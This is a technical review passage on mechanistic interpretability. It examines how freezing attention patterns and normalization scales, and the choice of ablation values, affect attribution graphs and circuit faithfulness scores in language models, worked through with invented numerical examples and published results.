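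They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, expecting the model to work out the colour and compare it with the one stated. Instead, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't match. Changing "yellow" features to "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished between 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23.

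Unlike the earlier patching experiments, these interventions let the attention patterns change, so they can detect effects that a frozen pattern hides. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to get the full effect, and suspected that later heads were compensating for the ones they changed. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many changes. Freezing these patterns is the same kind of contingency as holding Billy's rock at "does not hit". They left a closer study of the compensation for future work, so it remains unclear whether the frozen heads were idle backups or were already contributing.

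### Limits of attributing scores

A large contribution to an attention score need not affect the attention pattern, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 5 and 3, which become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If one query feature adds 3 to both scores, removing it leaves scores of 2 and 0 and the same weights. The feature would be the largest contributor to the first score, but it is not a cause of the pattern.

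Kamath and colleagues recognize that explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to others. Their method calculates contributions at other positions, including negative contributions, but researchers must still inspect them manually to find the important ones. They also leave out information about word order. This could matter for induction if a text mentions several aunts, since the model should probably attend to the most recent one.

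The features that drive a score can also differ between studies. Kamath and colleagues found that, in the French prompt for "the opposite of small", "opposite" features in the query helped the model produce "grand". Inhibiting them led the model towards synonyms of "small". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studies the opposite of "large" in a model trained to use fewer attention connections. Five key–query pairs in late layers carried 80% of the attribution between the "large" features and the answer "small". The paper describes its results as agreeing with those of Kamath and colleagues, and both studies support the idea that attention performs the reversal. In the sparse model, however, the "opposite" features contributed mainly to the keys, while features for brackets shaped the queries.

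### Replacing attention as well as the MLPs

Much of the later work kept the original design. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, freezes attention patterns but leaves the OV matrices in the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of similar features but takes the graphs as given, with attention frozen. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing with transcoders to models that process images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to an image generator.

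When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had yet reproduced the method of Kamath and colleagues on open models. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced a new type of graph on the interpretability website Neuronpedia that includes attention in a different way. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University had developed what it calls complete replacement models, which replace attention layers as well as MLPs. Neuronpedia can generate the new graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

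The attention replacement, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), consists of many simple attention units, only some of which are active at a time. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that each unit appears in the graph as its own node. Selecting a node shows the features that contributed most to the unit's attention, both individually and as pairs of query and key features.

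This changes which variables a test of actual causation can use. An experimenter could freeze the attention of one Lorsa unit while the others respond, whereas the original graphs freeze every attention pattern in the model. But like a transcoder feature, a Lorsa unit is part of a trained approximation, so a witness found in the replacement model still has to be checked in the original model. The lists of contributing features also come from the clean run, so to find out whether a unit would have attended elsewhere without one of those features, the experimenter has to remove the feature and recompute the attention.

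## Frozen normalization scales

Attribution graphs freeze a model's normalization denominators as well as its attention patterns. Each denominator depends on everything in the residual stream, so removing one component rescales what later layers receive from all the others. Freezing the denominator prevents this rescaling. Whether that affects a judgment about actual causation depends on where the normalization step is in the network and how the experimenter defines the outcome.

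### What the scale does

Most language models use LayerNorm or a close relative called RMSNorm. If x is the residual stream at one position, a vector with H coordinates, LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, where σ = √((1/H) Σ_h (x_h − μ)² + ε).

Here μ is the average of the coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learned vectors γ and β rescale and shift each coordinate. RMSNorm uses the same formula without subtracting μ.

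Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that researchers can fold μ, γ and β into the weights of neighbouring layers, because these steps are linear, but cannot fold in the one remaining step, the division by σ. Since σ is proportional to the length of the centred stream, a head that writes a long vector shrinks every other component's contribution when the next layer reads the stream, even if the head's vector is orthogonal to theirs.

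### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution applies the formula for a direct effect to a component's whole output c. As before, w is the direction that raises a logit, or the difference between two logits, and σ is the final scale recorded in the clean run:

attribution = w · c / σ.

This equals the amount the score would fall if the researcher removed c and froze everything after it, including the final scale.

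In an invented example, the final stream is the sum of two orthogonal contributions, c and r, with lengths 6 and 8. The scale here is the length of the sum, 10. Before scaling, c adds 12 to the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John"), and r adds 8. The last column gives the probability of "Mary" if these are the only two tokens.

| Run | Unscaled difference | Scale | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
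|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| c removed, scale frozen | 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| c removed, scale recomputed | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| r removed, scale frozen | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| r removed, scale recomputed | 12 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

The attributions are 1.2 for c and 0.8 for r, which add up to the clean score of 2.0. When the scale is not frozen, removing c lowers the score by only 1.0. Removing r does not lower it, because the stream shortens just enough to make up for the loss.

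The gap can be large in real models. Baroni and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 512 tokens to calculate the direct logit attribution of every attention head in GPT-2 small for the correct next token. They compared this with the change from subtracting the head's output and recomputing the final scale. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect (95% confidence interval, 30% to 66%).

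Studies that report "direct effects" differ in how they treat the scale. Wang and colleagues recomputed it when they patched paths to the logits. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, studied how personas such as "good student" affect the answers of small Llama and Qwen models. They swapped a component's output in the stream before the final normalization, which also lets the scale change.

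### When the final scale changes a verdict

Suppose the outcome is that "Mary" has the highest logit. The final scale divides every logit by the same positive number, so it cannot change their order. "Mary" therefore has the highest logit with the scale frozen if and only if it does with the scale recomputed. A witness that includes the final scale in W remains a witness if we take the scale out, so freezing this scale cannot change what counts as a cause of the top token.

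The argument assumes that the model adds nothing to the logits after the division, but LayerNorm adds β. Nanda reports in *Attribution Patching* that in GPT-2 small this bias favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, compared with a total logit difference of about 3 in the name task. If the invented example had a constant of 0.9 in favour of "John", removing c would leave "Mary" behind by 0.1 with the scale frozen and ahead by 0.1 with it recomputed. Nanda notes that the bias cancels in an average over pairs of prompts with the names exchanged, but a claim about actual causation concerns a single prompt, where the bias does not cancel. Llama's version of RMSNorm has no β, so the argument holds there without this exception.

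Probabilities depend on the size of the logit difference as well as its sign. Let the outcome be that "Mary" has a probability above 0.70. Removing c alone leaves the probability at 0.73, so c is not a but-for cause. Removing c while freezing the scale at 10 lowers the probability to 0.69, so c is an actual cause under the modified definition, with the scale as the only variable in W.

This case resembles the antidote in Bodyguard. c lengthens the stream, which reduces r's contribution from 1.0 to 0.8, and part of what c adds only makes up for that reduction. If we judge c by whether its presence was needed to pass 0.70, it is a spurious cause. A researcher dividing the clean score of 2.0 among the components could still reasonably credit c with 1.2.

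### Components that act through the scale

Freezing the final scale can also hide a cause. Suppose a component n has length 6, is orthogonal to the rest of the stream, and adds nothing to the logit difference. The rest has length 8 and adds 8 before normalization. The full stream has length 10, so the normalized logit difference is 8/10 = 0.8, and "Mary" has a probability of 0.69. Without n, the difference rises to 8/8 = 1.0 and the probability to 0.73. If the outcome is that the probability stays below 0.70, n is a but-for cause. But direct logit attribution gives n a score of zero, and removing n with the scale frozen leaves the probability at 0.69.

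Some real neurons, called confidence neurons, work in roughly this way. They are in a model's last MLP layer and write long vectors, but they affect all logits about equally, so they change how confident the model is without favouring any token. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, one neuron at a time, and the model's predictions got worse each time. In a version of the model with a constant normalization scale, the same ablations had no effect. This supports earlier work that found that confidence neurons act mainly through the normalization step.

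The scale may also help a model discard information. Ameisen and colleagues observed that the residual stream in their 18-layer model grows longer from layer to layer, as others had found in GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. One conjecture is that a layer can write new information in a longer vector instead of erasing old information, because the larger denominator then shrinks the old contribution. If so, a clean freeze would preserve the shrinkage even after the experimenter removed the component that caused it.

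### Scales in earlier layers

The argument about the top token works because the final scale affects all logits equally. An earlier scale affects only one layer's input. That layer adds its output to the residual stream, which also contains contributions the scale does not affect, so changing the scale alters the balance between them.

For example, using the same numbers, let c and r be the contributions to the stream before an attention head in a middle layer, and suppose the head copies the scaled difference into the final stream. The rest of the network contributes −0.9, and c affects the output only through this head.

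| Run | Head's contribution | Rest of network | Sum before the final scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.0 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| c removed, earlier scale frozen | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| c removed, earlier scale recomputed | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

"Mary" now loses only if the earlier scale stays frozen, and dividing by the final scale cannot change that. The rest of the network has the same role that the bias had before. This also shows that the verdict can change even if the head does nothing nonlinear.

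The scale can also change the output through nonlinear layers. An MLP neuron with a threshold of 0.9 would be inactive at an input of 0.8 and active at 1.0. In an attention head, a larger scale at the query position shrinks the attention scores and makes the weights more even. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, but halving the scores gives 0.73 and 0.27. The head still attends most to the same position, but with less weight.

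A single normalization step can feed several computations. Baroni and colleagues split the step before each attention layer of their modified GPT-2 into one copy for the queries and keys and another for the values. An experimenter could then freeze the scale that affects a head's attention pattern while letting the scale on its values change.

### Normalization as self-repair

Part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured in 2024 came from the final scale, although they had expected nearly all of it to come from later heads and MLPs. Let S and S′ be the final scale before and after ablating a head, and let ΔDE be the change in the head's direct effect measured with the original scale. If no later head or MLP responds, then

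Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

The first term amplifies the model's original score, and the second rescales the loss. For the logit difference in the example, with S = 10, S′ = 8 and ΔDE = −1.2, the terms are 0.5 and −1.5. The score therefore falls by 1.0 instead of 1.2, and self-repair is 0.2.

This kind of compensation requires the ablation to shorten the stream. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using a million tokens of training text and keeping the 2% where the head had the largest direct effect. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, 99% when they used its average output, and all of them when they used zero.

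Pythia models run the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a last-layer head. Setting the output of another head in that layer to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Removing r from the example would have the same effect if r had added less than 8 to the unscaled difference.

Rushing and Nanda also estimated how much normalization contributed to self-repair across models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For each head, they subtracted the changes in the direct effects of later heads and MLPs from the total self-repair, and attributed the remainder to the final normalization scale. Across many layers, the remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect.

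That figure is a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of all self-repair. It covers only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects, and the percentage for each token was limited to between 0 and 100. Without those two steps, the averages took extreme values. Rushing and Nanda recommend treating the result as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

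Self-repair through the final normalization scale affects the top token differently from repair by a backup head. If ablating a head leaves "Mary" behind "John", a backup head can put "Mary" ahead again. Bias terms aside, a smaller final scale can only widen the gap. Some of the self-repair that appears in logits therefore could not have restored the original answer.

### Frozen denominators in attribution graphs

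An attribution graph freezes the normalization denominators at every layer, including those that can affect the top token. Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely the local replacement model, which treats these denominators as constants, matches the original model's response to changes. They disturbed both models at a single token position by changing an earlier feature, adding a random direction, or adding the direction that a feature reads from the residual stream. At each later layer, they compared the resulting changes in the two models' activations.

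One layer after the disturbance, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These discrepancies compounded over later layers. The direction of the response became gradually less accurate, but errors in its size could become what the researchers called "catastrophically" bad. Larger sets of features made these size errors worse.

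Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing denominators explain why the sizes differ so much even where the directions agree. One reason to expect this is that a recomputed scale keeps the normalized stream at a fixed length, say 1, so no disturbance can change it by more than 2, whereas a frozen scale sets no such limit. Each layer then passes its exaggerated response to the next. Suppose the stream has length 8 and a disturbance adds an orthogonal vector of length 6. The normalized stream changes by 0.75 with the scale frozen and 0.63 with it recomputed. If the added vector has length 60, the changes are 7.5 and 1.3.

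The two models differ in more than normalization, however. The researchers froze attention patterns in both, so attention cannot explain the gap, but the replacement model also uses transcoder features in place of MLPs, and these may respond to a disturbance differently from the MLPs they approximate. Repeating the test with the original model's denominators frozen as well would show how much of the gap normalization accounts for.

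### Models with a constant scale

Baroni and colleagues removed the variable scale from the model itself by replacing σ in each of GPT-2's normalization steps with a constant based on σ's average over many tokens. Changing all the steps at once damaged the model irreparably, so they changed one at a time and fine-tuned the model after each change.

This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On filtered text, the new models' prediction loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's. On unfiltered text, the largest model's average loss was extremely high, apparently because it was far too confident on a few passages. Direct logit attribution is exact in these models because they no longer have a final scale to recompute.

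Fine-tuning a model to have a constant scale differs from freezing the scale in an experiment, because fine-tuning also changed the model's other equations. In the original GPT-2 Medium, for example, the first token's vector is nearly ten times as long as the others, but in the modified model it is about the same length. The modified model also made more confident predictions. A component that causes an answer in the modified model may not cause it in the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution about substituting one model for the other.

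Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate of the stream separately. This removes the shared scale, so a component no longer affects how a layer reads coordinates that the component does not write to. But the function is still nonlinear, and Baroni and colleagues observed in 2025 that the most capable models were still trained with normalization.

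### Constant scales in gradient methods

Many researchers now treat the scale as a constant only when they compute gradients. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates the effect of patching each component by multiplying the component's change between two prompts by the gradient of the score. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover every component, but it is accurate only where the network behaves almost linearly. Nanda found that it worked well for individual heads in GPT-2 small and badly for the whole residual stream. He partly blamed LayerNorm, because whether a change counts as small depends on the size of the rest of the stream.

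Baroni and colleagues tested this explanation with 480 prompts for the name task. Attribution patching was no more accurate in the version of GPT-2 small with constant normalization scales than in an ordinary fine-tuned version, so other nonlinearities must cause much of the error.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the gradient instead of the model. It borrows rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among its components and tries to keep the total the same from layer to layer. Normalization can make that total collapse. In the invented example, multiplying the ordinary gradient by each contribution gives 0.48 for c and −0.48 for r, which sum to zero because lengthening the whole stream has no effect after normalization. Treating the scale as a constant gives 1.2 and 0.8, the same values as direct logit attribution.

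Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with ordinary activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. RelP also holds constant the attention patterns and part of each activation function, so these results do not isolate the effect of freezing the scale.

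If linear layers keep their ordinary gradients, holding all of these factors constant makes GPT-2 linear. A component's RelP score is then exactly the change in the output that would occur in a run with all of them frozen. The high correlation therefore implies that, for MLP outputs on this task, such runs would give a pattern of effects very similar to patching with nothing frozen. But the correlation would be the same if one method doubled every effect, so it cannot show whether the two would agree about an outcome that depends on a threshold.

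RelP freezes the normalization scale at values that depend on the direction of patching. Jafari and colleagues compute the gradient on the original prompt, so the scale keeps its clean values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent and specific circuits are, uses RelP in the denoising direction and computes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, so it freezes normalization scales and attention patterns at their corrupted values. These are actual values only if the corrupted output is the event to be explained.

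## Circuit faithfulness scores and the values given to non-circuit components

Researchers often combine the components they have found into a circuit and claim that it is responsible for some behaviour. To check this, they usually run the circuit on the clean prompt, give every component outside it a replacement value, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The held set W then contains everything outside the circuit. This test shows whether the behaviour persists without the other components' original values, whereas a witness shows that changing a cause removes the outcome.

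### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual measure is faithfulness. Let m be a score such as the logit difference, F the full network, C the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ the network with every component replaced. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(F) − m(∅)).

If the full network scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully replaced network −1, faithfulness is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Wang and colleagues instead reported the circuit's score as a percentage of the full network's, which would be 75% here.

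Either measure can fall below 0 or above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which looks for circuits that process ambiguous sentences, reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that oppose the answer.

A faithfulness score also doesn't directly measure whether a particular event occurs. In the example, "Mary" stays ahead as long as m(C) is above 0, which requires a faithfulness of only 0.2. But a circuit with a high average faithfulness can still give the wrong name on some prompts.

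Wang and colleagues added two further criteria. A circuit is complete if removing any set K of its components affects the circuit and the full network alike:

|m(C∖K) − m(F∖K)| is small for every K ⊆ C.

It is minimal if each of its components v makes a difference once some set K of the others is gone:

|m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)| is large for some K ⊆ C∖{v}.

Suppose two name movers, A and B, are redundant, so that the score is 4 if either is present and 0 if neither is. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete because removing A reduces the circuit's score to 0 while the full network's score stays at 4. The circuit {A, B} is faithful and complete. It is also minimal because removing A changes the score once B has been removed, even though removing A alone does not.

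In the minimality test, K is a contingency that gives other components values they did not actually have. Only the older definitions of actual causation allow such contingencies, so only they count A as a cause by itself, as in the forest fire example.

### Why clean values cannot test a circuit

If the researcher held the non-circuit components at their clean values, the circuit's components would receive their usual inputs and compute their usual outputs, so the score would be exactly m(F). The same would happen with a randomly chosen circuit or with no circuit. The test can therefore distinguish good circuits from bad ones only if some non-circuit components take values they did not have on the clean prompt.

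Halpern notes that condition AC2(b-u) follows immediately when the variables in W keep their actual values. Freezing components at their clean-run values can therefore provide a witness, but it gives no evidence that the unfrozen components are sufficient for the outcome.

### What a faithful circuit is sufficient for

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, and asks what "sufficient" means in a causal model. He distinguishes several ways in which X = x can be sufficient for Y = y:

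- Weak sufficiency: Y = y follows when we set X to x and leave every other variable alone.
- Direct sufficiency: Y = y follows whatever values we give to all the other variables.
- Strong sufficiency: X = x is directly sufficient for a set of variables that includes Y. Variables in the set may affect each other, but no setting of the variables outside it changes any of their values.

Beckers does not discuss neural networks, but his distinctions make the claim behind a faithfulness test more precise. Let E be the token embeddings, e their clean values, W the non-circuit components and φ the outcome. The most ambitious claim about a circuit is that

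[E ← e, W ← w] φ for every possible w.

This has the same form as AC2(c), a condition Halpern and Pearl used in 2005 to define "strong causation". Beckers places it between weak and strong sufficiency. A faithfulness run checks one setting w, or a sample of settings.

Strong sufficiency would also require the circuit's own components to keep their clean values, but faithfulness scores do not measure whether they do. In an invented example, the circuit consists of P = 2 + R and Q = 2 − R, where R is outside the circuit, and the output score is P + Q. On the clean prompt R = 1, so P = 3, Q = 1 and the output score is 4. Replacing R with 0 changes both P and Q to 2, but the output score is still 4, so the circuit counts as perfectly faithful even though neither component keeps its clean value.

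No realistic transformer circuit could satisfy the condition for every w. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, so non-circuit components could change the answer, whatever the circuit did, by adding a large enough vector against "Mary". A researcher therefore has to restrict the values of w for which the condition must hold, and does so by choosing what replaces the non-circuit components' outputs.

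Beckers also proves that the modified definition is equivalent to one version of the necessary-element idea, at least when the outcome is a single variable having a particular value. That version requires weak sufficiency in the actual context, which variables set to their actual values always satisfy. The modified definition therefore depends entirely on necessity. A faithfulness score does not test whether individual components are necessary, so a circuit can contain idle components and still be perfectly faithful.

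If the replacement values come from a corrupted prompt, a faithfulness test provides some evidence under the older definitions. Like a successful denoising run, it confirms one instance of AC2(b), with the words that differ between the prompts as the candidate cause. It shows that those words can produce the answer through the circuit alone while the rest of the network keeps its values from the corrupted prompt.

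### Five kinds of replacement

An invented network shows how the replacement values affect the score. Component A is 1 if the answer is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John". Component H always equals A. Component G registers that a name should come next, so it is 1 on every prompt in the task. The score is d = 4AG + H, which is 5 on the clean prompt. A researcher proposes that A alone is the circuit.

| Replacement | G | H | d with A intact | d with A replaced too | Faithfulness |
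|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over the task | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Prompt with the names swapped | 1 | −1 | 3 | −5 | 0.8 |
| Optimized constants | 1.25 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |

Taking G and H from a random prompt in the task would give a score of 5 or 3, depending on which name correctly completes that prompt.

Zero ablation removes G's contribution, which A depends on, so the circuit fails. Mean ablation and name swapping leave G at 1 because G is the same on every prompt. The optimized constants are chosen to bring the output as close as possible to the full network's over the whole task. They raise G to 1.25, a value it never takes, which exactly offsets the loss of H.

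In general, the five kinds of replacement create these contingencies:

| Replacement | Contingency | Could the component take this value? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | It writes nothing, so even information common to all prompts disappears | Rarely, for a whole head or MLP |
| Mean | It supplies what the chosen prompts share and an average of the rest | Usually not on any single prompt |
| Resampled | It acts as it does on another prompt from the task | Yes, on that prompt |
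| Corrupted prompt | It acts as if a relevant detail of the prompt were different | Yes, on the corrupted prompt |
| Optimized constant | It supplies whichever fixed value does the least damage | Not necessarily |

The last column treats each component separately. Even when every value comes from a real prompt, the run combines those values with a circuit processing a different prompt, and it may be that no prompt would produce that combination. Values from one corrupted prompt are at least consistent with each other, which may not be true if each component's value comes from a different prompt.

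### Nodes and edges

A researcher can specify a circuit as a list of components or as a list of connections between them. Node ablation replaces a non-circuit component's output for every component that receives it. Edge ablation replaces only what one component receives from another, so it can also ablate a connection between two circuit components that the circuit leaves out. Describing edge ablation as a contingency requires the same edge variables as path patching.

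Node ablation and edge ablation can give very different scores. In the invented circuit from the discussion of path patching, N copies H and the score is d = 3N − 4H + 2. Suppose the proposed circuit contains both components and the connections from the input to H, from H to N and from N to the output. Node ablation replaces nothing, because both components are in the circuit, so d keeps its clean value of 1. Edge ablation sets the connection from H to the output, which the circuit omits, to its corrupted value of 0. The score rises to 5, or 500% of the original, because that connection had been reducing the model's preference for "Mary".

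### How far scores moved in 2024

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices affect the scores of published circuits. They describe an ablation method by six choices:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths;
- which replacement values to use;
- which token positions to include;
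- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that each one's combination of choices differed from all the others.

Miller and colleagues' main case was the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for the name task in GPT-2 small. In their original test, Wang and colleagues replaced nodes with their means over prompts that contain three unrelated names, and took account of token positions. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues changed one part of this procedure at a time.

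| Change | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts that name the subject first | Higher than for prompts that name the indirect object first |
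| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The version that best matched the original hypothesis ablated edges at specific token positions, and its median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that if Wang and colleagues had seen results like this, they would have had much less confidence in the circuit and might have included different edges.

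The order of averaging and dividing matters because the full model's logit difference is very small on some prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. In the real data, a few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands.

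The circuit's score also varied widely between less extreme prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50%. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. A circuit that is far too strong on some prompts and far too weak on others can average near 100% without matching the model's score on any of them.

They found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One, in a small attention-only model, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. When they ablated edges, this circuit performed significantly better with mean values than with resampled ones. Its scores were low when token positions were taken into account, which suggests that it relies on computation at positions outside its published description.

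The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Ablating the whole model with mean values left its accuracy at about 33%, the same as random guessing. With resampled values, accuracy was 0% both for the fully ablated model and for the circuit. Each corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport, so the replaced components favored a wrong answer, and the circuit had to outweigh them as well as work without their normal contribution. Miller and colleagues point out that the circuit's discoverers wanted to find where the model recalls the sport, not a full circuit, so the failure does not refute their hypothesis.

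#### A compiled model with a known algorithm

In a trained model, nobody knows the correct circuit in advance. Miller and colleagues therefore also used Tracr models, which are tiny transformers compiled from a written program instead of trained. One of these models outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only information that an attention head in this model uses from its connection to the input is the position of each token.

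Whether this connection belongs in the circuit depends on the value that replaces it. Resampling leaves the positions unchanged, because the first token is in first place in every string, so the model works without the connection. Zero ablation deletes the positions, and the model fails. An earlier study treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct but tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the standard and adapted two of the algorithms to work with edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

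They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". For the name task, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should only choose between names. In the invented network, the corresponding choice is whether to count G as part of the circuit or treat it as background.

#### Replacing the rest or restoring the circuit

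Noising everything outside a circuit and denoising the circuit itself are different tests, although they can appear to measure the same thing. Miller and colleagues note that denoising lets clean information leave the circuit and travel through connections the circuit does not include. Noising prevents this when the researcher ablates edges.

Denoising can also make a circuit's earlier parts redundant, as in the "Nobel Peace" example, so a circuit could pass even if its description of the earlier steps were wrong.

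### Searching for the least harmful value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that most replacement values do two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or leave later components with contradictory inputs. Only deletion should count when measuring how much a component's information matters.

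Their method replaces the component with a constant a\*, chosen to keep the model's outputs on the task as close as possible to the originals:

a\* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))].

Here X is a random prompt from the task, M(X) is the normal output, M(X, a) is the output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. In practice, Li and Janson start with a at the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

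No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best one. Any additional damage from zeros, means or resampled values must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on individual heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small in the name task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. Optimal ablation's ranking of components also had the highest correlation with the ranking from corrupted prompts, at 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. They regard corrupted prompts as the best of the earlier methods, but the values taken from those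 prompts still depend on the original prompt and can reveal information about it.

A circuit that performs well under optimal ablation meets a weaker standard of sufficiency than AC2(c). AC2(c) requires the outcome to hold under every setting of the non-circuit components, whereas success with optimized constants shows only that it holds under a setting chosen to preserve it. A constant carries no information about which name to produce on a particular prompt, but it can strengthen a signal from the circuit, as raising G to 1.25 did in the invented network. Failure is more informative, because if a circuit performs badly even with the best constants, no other constants can improve its average performance on that task and measure.

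Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with a set of statistical tests. They tested whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localized in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had hard-coded into a model, fitted these criteria, while the circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

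### The 2025 benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, standardized many of the choices that had varied between studies. Its circuit track covers the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, using four models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Every evaluation takes its replacement values from fixed corrupted prompts supplied with each original prompt. Mueller and colleagues prefer these values because a component could actually take them, but they acknowledge that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task.

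They also divide faithfulness into two measures, because researchers had been using the term for different goals. Both use circuits of many sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion k of the network's edges, then

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a circuit includes components that help the model do the task, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 because it omits components that suppress task performance improves the CPR, but counts as an error of 0.3 in the CMD. Mueller and colleagues estimate both scores from circuits of ten sizes, ranging from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges.

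The best method overall was a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. Activation patching, which measures each edge exactly, was less reliable. It had a CMD of 0.02 for the name task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, where random circuits scored 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because they used fewer examples for activation patching, which is slow, and partly because the effect of ablating one edge may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

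They also compared replacement values by running ordinary attribution patching with corrupted-prompt values, means and optimized constants. The first three result columns show CMD (lower is better). The last shows how well each version identified the edges of a known circuit that the researchers had trained into a model (1 is perfect).

| Values used to find the circuit | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen 2.5, names | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
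|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Optimized constant | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

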